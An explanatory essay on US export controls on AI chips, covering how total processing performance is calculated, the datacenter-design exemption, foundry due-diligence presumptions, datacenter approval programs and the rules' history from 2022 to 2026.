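# Should Export Controls on AI Chips Depend on Datacenters?

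## What do AI chip export controls restrict, and how can they refer to a datacenter?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep those chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American controls on commercial technology. When it revised the chip rules in 2023, BIS (2023) justified them by saying that AI models trained on such chips can help design weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the models in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily.

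Some export controls on AI chips depend on how powerful a chip is. Others depend on datacenters, which are facilities that house large numbers of networked computers. These rules can depend on whether the maker designed the chip for a datacenter, which country the datacenter is in, or whose work it does. It is reasonable to question whether the rules should refer to datacenters, because people can move a chip out of one, and a customer on another continent can use the chip remotely. Answering that question requires some knowledge of the hardware and of what the law means by an export.

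### The chips and the buildings

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for drawing computer games. AI models mostly multiply grids of numbers, called matrices, and a GPU is faster at this than an ordinary central processor because it can do many of the multiplications at the same time, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Since 2017, NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market, has added special circuits for multiplying matrices. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one cycle of the chip's clock.

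A single chip is far too small for a leading model. NVIDIA's H100, from its 2022 generation, has 80 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's data sheet illustrates the chip's speed with a model that has 395 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 790 gigabytes, or the memory of about ten chips. Training takes many more chips, and NVIDIA's projections for that model go up to 8,000 GPUs. The chips must keep exchanging results, so operators join them with very fast links; one NVIDIA system connects up to 256 H100s. Each H100 can draw 700 watts, so 8,000 of them can draw 5.6 megawatts, not counting cooling. A datacenter supplies the power, cooling and cabling that thousands of chips need to work as one machine, but the owner can still unplug any H100 and sell it separately.

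The user of a chip does not have to own it. In cloud computing, a provider keeps the chips and customers rent their computing power, sending data and instructions over the internet and getting results back. Using chips over a network without holding them is called remote access. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two large cases. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, reportedly used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian datacenter, and the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000. Both arrangements were legal at the time.

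### What the law counts as an export

The reason is how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, define an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines it in mostly physical terms, as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner". A shipment that only passes through a country on its way counts as an export to the country where it ends up. Showing software code or technical knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, but a chip has to cross the border to count as one.

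American goods remain subject to the EAR abroad, however often they change hands, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a reexport. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. A Malaysian company therefore makes an in-country transfer if it sells its H100s to another company in Malaysia, and it may make one if it puts the chips to a different use, even if they never move. The EAR also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, which matters for NVIDIA because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures its H100.

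A license is BIS's permission for a transaction of this kind. Many goods don't need one. Whether a seller needs a license depends on what the item is, which country it will end up in, who will use it there, and for what. The seller first finds the item on the US control list, where entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. The seller then looks up the destination. The restricted countries under the chip rules are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. An end-use control can require a license because of the item's intended use, even if the item could otherwise go to that destination without one. License exceptions let a seller ship without applying for a license if the deal meets set conditions.

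Whether an exporter can get a required license depends partly on the destination. In 2023 BIS announced that it would by default deny applications to send advanced AI chips to restricted countries, and by default approve most applications for the other countries the rule covered. Where approval is the default, the license requirement mostly lets officials examine the buyer and attach conditions.

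Export controls fit renting badly because the chip stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a cloud or grid was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS would presumably have refused to let INF Tech import 2,300 Blackwell chips, but it had no rule against the company using them in Indonesia. BIS could have made limits on remote access a condition of its chip export licenses, but Tan notes that it had not historically done so. It could not do even that for datacenters inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that passed the House of Representatives, would redefine exports to include remote access. BIS's rule of November 2026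 keeps the existing definition and targets the chips that a provider would use to supply the service.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main American measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and is the basic unit of matrix multiplication. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip can often perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit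 length makes the two rates comparable. If the results still differ, the highest is used.

The H100 makes a good worked example, partly because it is easy to get wrong. For the version that NVIDIA calls SXM, the data sheet gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The footnote explains that the figure is "shown with sparsity" and that the figure without it is half as large. Sparsity is a shortcut. If at least two of every four neighboring numbers in a matrix are zero, the chip can skip the pointless multiplications and in effect go twice as fast. BIS does not count the shortcut, and bases TPP on "dense" matrices, those without the convenient zeros. The calculation therefore runs:

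1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion dense operations per second

989.5 × 16 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800

The calculation leaves out the formula's factor of 2 because NVIDIA's figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The 8-bit figure, 3,958 before halving, gives the same TPP. At 64 bits the chip reaches only 67 trillion operations per second, which would give 4,288, too low to set the chip's TPP.

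Forgetting to halve the advertised figure gives a TPP of nearly 31,700. The data sheet also lists 989, but for a different number format and with its own asterisk, so that entry is not the figure needed here. Advertised figures for other chips also need to be halved when they include this kind of sparsity.

TPP adds up across chips. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,700, and officials can add up the TPP of a whole datacenter in the same way. The rules also use performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the parts that use a modern, non-planar type of transistor.

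TPP is attractive to regulators because it is a property of the chip alone. Exporters and officials can both calculate it from published specifications before anything ships, and it is the same wherever the chip is used. It is a somewhat artificial number, though. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's published peak performance figures assume a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly, and that the controls on these chips don't depend on the size or speed of their memory, which matters a great deal for AI. TPP also doesn't show how many other chips the owner has or who is using them.

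### Four kinds of rule

A rule can refer to a datacenter as a label on the chip, as a place, or as the use of a facility for certain customers. It can also depend on performance alone. It is useful to distinguish these four kinds of rule because an argument that defeats one may not apply to the others.

- Label-based control depends on what the maker designed or marketed the chip for. Example: entry 3A090 leaves out a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker neither designed nor marketed it for datacenters.
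- Location-based control depends on where the chips are. Example: since November 2026 advanced AI chips need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
- Facility-based control depends on what a datacenter does, for whom and on what scale, wherever it stands. Example: the November 2026 rule requires a license for chips when the sender knows that they will go into a datacenter that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a restricted country.
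- Performance-based control depends on the power of a chip, or of a quantity of chips, whatever building they are in. Example: one criterion in entry 3A090 covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including one that its maker sells to gamers.

The location and facility examples come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

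Suppose that a Malaysian company installs several thousand H100s near Kuala Lumpur and rents some of them to a firm with headquarters in Shanghai. A label-based control depends only on whether the H100 is a datacenter product, and there is little doubt that it is, since NVIDIA advertises it "for every data center". A location-based control depends on the chips being in Malaysia, so the answer may change if the company moves them to another country. A facility-based control depends on how much computing power goes to the Shanghai firm, so the company can need a license after signing a contract even if the chips stay where they are. A performance-based control starts from the chip's performance figure of 15,800, which stays the same wherever the chips are and whoever rents them.

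Real rules combine these elements. Entry 3A090 joins a performance threshold to a label and applies to a list of destinations. BIS also looks at buyers. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in a restricted country needs a license for these chips even if it operates elsewhere. The January 2026 rule on sales to China combines even more elements. Its conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity that goes to users in the United States, a laboratory test of every shipment, and a requirement that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

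Even export controls based on "performance alone" need more than a performance threshold, because a threshold by itself would treat Canada like China. Officials also need some way to tell permitted buyers from forbidden ones, and the dispute is over whether they should consider datacenters in making that distinction.

### The rules since 2022

Morrison Foerster describes a steady expansion of the controls "in fits and starts", and the role of datacenters in them has changed over that time.

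- October 2022: BIS creates entry 3A090 and restricts sales to China of chips that combine high performance with fast connections to other chips.
- October 2023: BIS drops the test of connection speed, adopts TPP and performance density, adds the datacenter label and covers more countries.
- January 2025: BIS issues the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and a revised scheme for approving trusted datacenters.
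- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaces the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds the control on datacenters that serve restricted customers.

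BIS (2026) said when announcing the last of these that it wanted to stop buyers from getting around the shipment limits by computing remotely in third countries. A TPP threshold on exports does not close that gap once the chips have lawfully reached Indonesia. But every mention of a datacenter also makes the rule depend on something less reliable than a chip's specifications: how its maker markets it, where it is located, which can change overnight, or a list of customers that only the operator can see. If chips can be moved, run with nobody in the building and used from another country, what can officials achieve by writing datacenters into a rule that they could not achieve with a performance threshold?

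## Does it matter whether a chip was designed or marketed for datacenters?

In October 2023, BIS extended the performance thresholds in entry 3A090 so far down that they would have covered ordinary gaming cards, and it added the datacenter label to exempt most of those cards. The label doesn't affect whether 3A090 covers a chip like the H100, whose TPP is far above the highest threshold. It determines the treatment of weaker chips, some of which are physically almost identical to each other.

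### What the exemption covers

The 2023 rule put the stronger chips in paragraph a of 3A090, which covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

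BIS added performance density because buyers could otherwise get around a TPP threshold by using several smaller chips to match a forbidden one. But a TPP of 1,600 is only about a tenth of an H100's, and a modern gaming chip easily reaches it. Density doesn't separate gaming chips from datacenter chips either, since foundries make both with the same advanced processes.

Note 2 to the entry therefore exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Either design or marketing for datacenters is enough to lose the exemption, so a chip designed for games no longer qualifies if the company later advertises it for server racks. BIS said it wanted to keep the expanded thresholds from catching more and more non-datacenter chips over time. It gave no technical test of what a chip is designed for, but asked the public how to define the exempt chips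 more specifically and how to limit the controls to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

A non-datacenter chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is still controlled under 3A090, but it is eligible for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Before sending such a chip to a restricted country, the exporter must notify BIS, which has 25 calendar days to review the notice with other agencies. If they don't object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship without a license. The exporter needs a written purchase order, and the exception excludes military users. Chips in paragraph b are also eligible for NAC, even if their makers sell them for datacenters.

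For a shipment to China, the 2023 rule worked out as follows:

| Performance of the chip | Designed or marketed for datacenters | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | Notice to BIS |
| TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License | Outside 3A090 |
| Other chips within the thresholds of paragraph b | Notice to BIS | Outside 3A090 |

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, complained that the notice was in practice a new license requirement. It asked for a right of appeal and for BIS to let exporters report after shipping. Its description of the notice seems fair, since an exporter who has to wait 25 days for a possible refusal is in much the same position as an applicant for a license with a short deadline.

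### Two pairs of NVIDIA cards

NVIDIA's L4 is a card for servers, and its RTX 4070 is a card for gaming computers. Both use a chip that NVIDIA calls AD104, which has an area of about 294.5 square millimeters. NVIDIA's specifications give the L4 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the RTX 4070 466 trillion. Both figures include sparsity, so they need to be halved:

L4: 485 ÷ 2 × 8 = 1,940, and 1,940 ÷ 294.5 ≈ 6.6

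RTX 4070: 466 ÷ 2 × 8 = 1,864, and 1,864 ÷ 294.5 ≈ 6.3

The L4 and the RTX 4070 both exceed 1,600 in TPP and 5.92 in performance density, so performance alone would put them in paragraph a of 3A090. Paragraph a does cover the L4, which can't use License Exception NAC because it is designed or marketed for datacenters. The RTX 4070 is outside 3A090 because it is not designed or marketed for datacenters.

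The two cards differ in ways that matter to a datacenter. The L4 draws 72 watts, compared with 200 for the RTX 4070 gaming card. It also relies on the server's fans for cooling and has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12. But the RTX 4070 reads its memory faster, at 504 gigabytes per second compared with 300. Memory speed usually limits how quickly a chip can generate text for one user, so the RTX 4070 may well be faster with a model small enough to fit on it. Neither card has NVIDIA's fast chip-to-chip links. The main argument for treating the L4 more strictly is that it is easier to install in bulk.

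The RTX 4090 is a larger gaming card, and NVIDIA rates it at 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity:

1,321 ÷ 2 × 8 = 5,284

That is above 4,800, so the card stays in 3A090 even though NVIDIA sells it to gamers. At the end of 2023 NVIDIA brought out a version for China, the RTX 4090D. It has the same peak clock speed, but only 14,592 of the chip's small processing cores are active, where the original has 16,384:

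5,284 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,706

The 4090D is about 2 percent below the threshold. Getting under 4,800 was not enough by itself, though. The chip has an area of about 609 square millimeters, which gives a density of 7.7, so an identical card that NVIDIA marketed for servers would need a license. The 4090D depends on the label as much as on the missing cores. (NVIDIA has also designed chips to fall below the thresholds for datacenter sale, where the label is no help.)

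### Why exempt gaming cards at all?

Without the exemption, an exporter would need a license to ship an RTX 4070 to a shop in China. The 2023 controls also applied well beyond China, to country groups with 45 members by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count. Engineers' workstations and car computers that process camera images can contain similarly powerful chips. BIS would have had to handle a great many license applications for products that people mostly use for games, design and driving.

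Another reason to worry less about these cards is that TPP overstates their training performance. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results at 32 bits to preserve accuracy. NVIDIA's gaming cards do this at half speed, so an RTX 4090 manages about 165 trillion such operations per second, against about 990 trillion for an H100. The H100 is therefore six times as fast at this work, although its TPP is only three times as high.

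Differences in memory and links widen the gap between datacenter and gaming chips. Training with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes before counting any working data. Fourteen H100s can hold that, but it would take 47 RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each. The RTX 4090s would also have to exchange results over ordinary computer connections at up to 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the links between H100s. Nobody with a choice would train a leading model this way. BIS nonetheless thought that a buyer with enough resources could train large AI systems on the weaker chips in 3A090, which is why it wanted notice of shipments to China.

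### Gaming cards in servers

The main objection to the label is that the seller chooses it. A computer needs driver software to operate an NVIDIA gaming card, and NVIDIA's license for that software forbids most use in datacenters. This helps NVIDIA keep its product lines separate, but the license is a private contract and does not physically prevent anyone from putting the cards in a server.

Workshops in China have been converting RTX 4090s for use in servers since at least late 2023. They take the processor off the gaming card, solder it to a slimmer board and fit a cooler that blows air straight through a server case. Later conversions also double the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes.

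The extra memory makes more difference to running models than to training them. If each parameter takes four bits, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 35 gigabytes. It is too big for the original card but fits on a converted one. To produce each token, or fragment of a word, the chip has to read all of those parameters once, so dividing memory speed by model size gives a rough ceiling for a single user:

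RTX 4090: 1,008 ÷ 35 ≈ 29 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 35 ≈ 96 tokens per second

Twenty-nine tokens per second is faster than most people read. But the largest models are many times bigger and have to be spread over many cards, where the slow connections become a problem again. So a converted card is quite good for running mid-sized models and adapting them to new tasks, and poor for training frontier models.

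That defense of the exemption was stronger in 2023 than it is now. BIS's questions to the public in 2023 were about training. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is concerned with computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and gaming cards are much more useful for running them than for training them.

A separate rule could in principle stop a Chinese company from assembling the exempt cards in large numbers. It requires a license for chips that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer in a restricted country, and BIS defines a supercomputer by its total capacity within a given space. One version of the threshold is 200 petaflops, or 200,000 trillion operations per second, at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. An RTX 4090D can perform about 73.5 trillion, so about 2,700 of them would meet it. But the rule depends on what the seller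 knows, and a dealer who sells the cards fifty at a time may not know that they will go into a supercomputer.

### What the industry wanted instead

In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed an exemption for mass-market chips instead of defending the label as BIS had written it. The proposal was modeled on an existing exemption for software. A chip would be exempt if shops sold it from stock to anyone and the buyer could install it without much help from the supplier. Officials can check these conditions more easily than a design team's intentions. However, the proposal had no TPP ceiling, so it would presumably have exempted the RTX 4090 as well. It also rested on the argument that governments can't effectively control goods sold this way, which may be true but isn't evidence that the goods are harmless.

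The association also proposed defining a datacenter as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through a complex infrastructure of networks, computing and storage. It hoped to separate the sites where many customers train models from the smaller computers that run models close to their users. The definition seems a poor fit for the problem, because a company that trains only its own models in its own building might argue that it doesn't share access with anyone. An exporter also couldn't use the definition to determine whether a particular chip was designed for a datacenter.

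The association's most pointed argument was that if a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is harmless enough to be exempt from 3A090 when its maker sells it to gamers, there is no security reason to deny the datacenter version, such as the L4, even the use of NAC. The rules do seem to treat the L4 and the RTX 4070 inconsistently, but BIS could fix that just as well by controlling both cards. BIS set the density threshold because many small chips can together match a large one, and that is also true of the RTX 4070 if the buyer accepts its fans and electricity costs.

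BIS itself had raised a more technical possibility, asking whether makers could build chips that work together only in limited groups, for example of up to 256, with communication outside the group capped at one gigabyte per second. Such a chip would be unsuitable for large-scale training whatever its maker called it. The association warned that foreign customers would avoid American chips with these mechanisms, fearing that the US government could use them for surveillance.

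### The foundry presumption

A seller's description of a chip is least useful when the seller is trying to deceive. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, had this problem with some of their customers. BIS (2025) reported that Chinese and other buyers kept trying to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A customer could understate a chip's performance, and its contract might bar the foundry from studying the design file. Even with the file, performance is hard to judge. The customer could also have another company package the chip into a more powerful product. In 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds.

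The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof for logic chips that a foundry makes with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it falls under 3A090.a and that it is "designed or marketed for datacenter". Without the second presumption, a customer could claim that the chip was exempt because it was for games and had a TPP below 4,800.

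The rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved or authorized the designer. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and Tesla. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that BIS considers low-risk, have no parent company in a restricted country, and agree to let the foundry report on their orders.
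- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS preferred to count transistors because a foundry and a packaging company can together check the number, whereas they may have to take the customer's word for a chip's TPP. None of the three routes depends on marketing. NVIDIA says the AD104, the chip in the RTX 4070, has 35.8 billion transistors. If a designer that BIS had neither approved nor authorized ordered an equivalent chip for a gaming card, BIS would presume that it was a datacenter chip, even if the card was advertised for video games.

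For a time it was unclear whether the rule still applied, because it relied on the worldwide license requirement of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged BIS to confirm that foundries still had to do the checks before sending unpackaged chips to unapproved designers outside China. He said such exports had supplied the Chinese company Huawei with millions of chips. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to December 31, 2026. After that date, only designers that have applied can count as authorized, and only for 180 days.

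The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and closed some of the ways around it. Morrison Foerster notes that the affected routes now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026), a reporter for the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, writes that both transistor-count routes are now closed to designers from China, Russia and the other countries in the control groups, and to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, leaving only the route for approved or authorized designers. 이 writes that BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to meet the transistor-count limits.

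On that account, a Thai company with a modest chip of five billion transistors must now obtain approved or authorized status, or its foundry must treat the chip as a controlled datacenter product. This holds even if the foundry can verify the transistor count. Chinese-owned designers can't join the approved list. The change is a sensible response to customers who split up their designs, but it is hard on honest small designers, who had been the main users of the transistor-count routes.

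### How much depends on the label

The label matters most for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, where it can determine whether an exporter needs a license. Above 4,800, it determines whether the exporter can use NAC. It does little to control the chips that companies use to train leading models, since those are far over the threshold and no one could plausibly sell them as gaming cards. When BIS eased its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it defined the eligible chips by a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

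Yet the label also affects newer rules that build on 3A090. The November 2026 control on datacenters that serve restricted customers covers the chips in that entry and the computers that contain them. The entry includes an L4 even when it is used in a desktop computer. It doesn't include the RTX 4090D, so a provider in Malaysia could apparently fill a datacenter with 4090Ds and rent them to a firm in Shanghai without needing a license under that control.

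If BIS dropped the datacenter label, its density threshold of 1,600 would cover the RTX 4070 and many similar cards. To avoid that, BIS would have to raise the threshold or measure the properties the label now stands in for, mainly how much memory a chip has and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Makers publish both figures, and BIS already uses a memory figure in its policy on sales to China.

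## What can a regulator do with a datacenter that it cannot do with a chip?

Once an exporter has shipped an H100, officials have little control over it. A large datacenter is easier to track because it stays in one place, uses a great deal of electricity, and has an identifiable operator. That operator will probably want more chips next year, so officials can require guards, cybersecurity, checks on who rents the computing power, regular reports, and access for inspectors.

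Datacenter rules can also separate large buyers from small ones, which a threshold for single chips can't do. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in one cluster, so when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it thought it could allow small shipments to most of the world as long as it controlled where companies built the large clusters. It expected foreign users to lose little, because the rule did not restrict access to finished models over the internet.

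Part of this is an argument for counting chips, though. BIS can limit the aggregate TPP that a buyer receives each year without knowing anything about the buyer's building. A datacenter adds a place where officials can check that the chips are still there, and an operator who has to account for them. How much this helps depends on what officials ask of the operator and whether they check the answers.

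### Finding datacenters from outside

The research organization Epoch AI has tried to find out how much an outsider can learn about the world's largest AI datacenters. Its analysts use satellite images, construction permits and other public sources to estimate each site's power, cost and computing capacity. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one datacenter if they share an operator or a hardware owner, usually when they are less than 10 kilometers apart.

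At its launch the dataset covered 13 large sites in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, these sites had the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the dataset had grown to cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

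That is a lot for a group that works from public sources. But most of the sites are in the United States, where a chip buyer doesn't need an export license, so the figure is weaker evidence about Malaysia or the Gulf. The capacity missing from the dataset isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI may not have got to it yet. Still, some of the discoveries involved luck. While studying a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft datacenters they hadn't known about. The technology website TechSpot reports that some facilities don't appear in any news story, rumor or existing database.

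Estimating the size of a site is also difficult. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the analysts count and measure the fans on the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site uses. TechSpot reports that the result can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. If the analysts estimated that a site had power for 50,000 H100s, the real number might be 25,000 or 100,000. They would also have to know that the chips were H100s, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

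An estimate like that could show that a country had several times as much computing power as its licenses allowed, but not that 1,000 chips had gone missing, because 1,000 H100s draw only 0.7 of the 35 megawatts that 50,000 use. Satellite images also don't show who is renting the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as a check on permits and company announcements, and as one of several ways to verify future agreements on AI. The study draws on Epoch AI's project, so it is not independent evidence of how accurate the estimates are.

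Unlike Epoch AI, an export authority can refuse to approve a sale until the operator discloses where the datacenter is, how many chips it holds and who uses them.

### Approving operators in advance

BIS set up the Data Center Validated End User program in September 2024. The program was open to operators in countries where advanced AI chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. An operator that passed one detailed review could then receive chips for its approved sites without a new license for every shipment. BIS says companies get predictable supplies in return for meeting American security requirements.

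The application was demanding. Under the BIS rule that created the program, an operator had to provide:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from doing so
- an account of any business with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists
- a description of the physical and digital security at each location, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and of the rules on employees' access
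- an information security plan that covered the logging of activity, the management of cloud customers' identities and access, and the response to incidents
- an account of how much computing power each intended use required
- plans for keeping prohibited suppliers out of its supply chain and for training its staff in export law.

The operator's government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the application. They could attach conditions to an approval, including a limit on the computing power the operator supplied to companies or countries of concern. BIS could therefore restrict remote access even though it did not regard remote access as an export.

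Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year on what chips they held, when the chips had arrived, who had received them, how the operators were using the computing power, and who their customers were. They could use the chips only at their own facilities. They could not hand them to another company in the same country and needed separate permission to send them abroad. BIS could suspend or revoke an operator's approval.

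A performance threshold provides none of this information. But the program still relied on a threshold, because an operator had no reason to apply unless the chips it wanted needed a license. BIS could also have written most of the same conditions into ordinary chip licenses. The main advantage of approving operators in advance was that officials could review each one closely once instead of starting again with every order. They also had time for close reviews, because BIS expected only about ten applications.

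### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule made the program part of a worldwide system. It required a license for the most powerful AI chips everywhere and sorted countries into three groups. The favored group was the United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those countries could generally receive chips there under a license exception if they certified they would follow certain rules. License applications for restricted countries such as China still faced a presumption of denial. The middle group was every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

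BIS limited how much computing power could go to the middle group. The last column of this table converts the limits into H100s, at a TPP of about 15,800 each.

| Way of supplying a country in the middle group | Limit in aggregate TPP | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders under a license exception | 26.9 million a year for each recipient | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for each country, in total through 2027 | 50,000 |
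| Ordinary licenses, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for each country | 100,000 |
| Approval as a national validated end user | For each company in each country: 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

BIS set the caps for national validated end users to keep their clusters about a year, or one generation, behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

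Companies from the favored countries could instead apply to become universal validated end users, which allowed them to build datacenters almost anywhere outside the restricted countries. BIS let each company place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

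BIS applied these caps to companies and countries, not to individual datacenters, while the security conditions applied to the sites. BIS explicitly allowed several national validated end users to each fill a cap in the same country, so the total there could be far larger than the table suggests. A universal validated end user had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. But the public list of approved sites could give the company's corporate address instead of the building's, which would not have helped an outsider match the list to satellite images.

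BIS never enforced the caps. It announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. The risk-analysis company Kharon reported that BIS also objected that the rule would harm diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

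The simpler rule took a long time to appear. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, the worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for restricted customers. BIS formally withdrew the requirement in November 2026 but, Morrison Foerster notes, kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that develop, make or store the controlled hardware.

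BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before anyone had tested its security conditions, so the rule's collapse is weak evidence against inspecting datacenters. It is stronger evidence that ranking countries publicly provokes political opposition, since the countries in the middle group had strong reason to object.

### Chips for the Gulf

The United States has since dealt with the Gulf states through agreements with particular governments and companies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would allow the UAE to import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE could have imported about 50,000 H100s over three years through ordinary licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or the equivalent,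 subject to security and reporting requirements.

Since July 10, 2026, several of the largest buyers in the UAE have not needed a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) lists the Emirati government's agencies, including its armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license, but they can apply to join the list, and officials have 30 days to decide.

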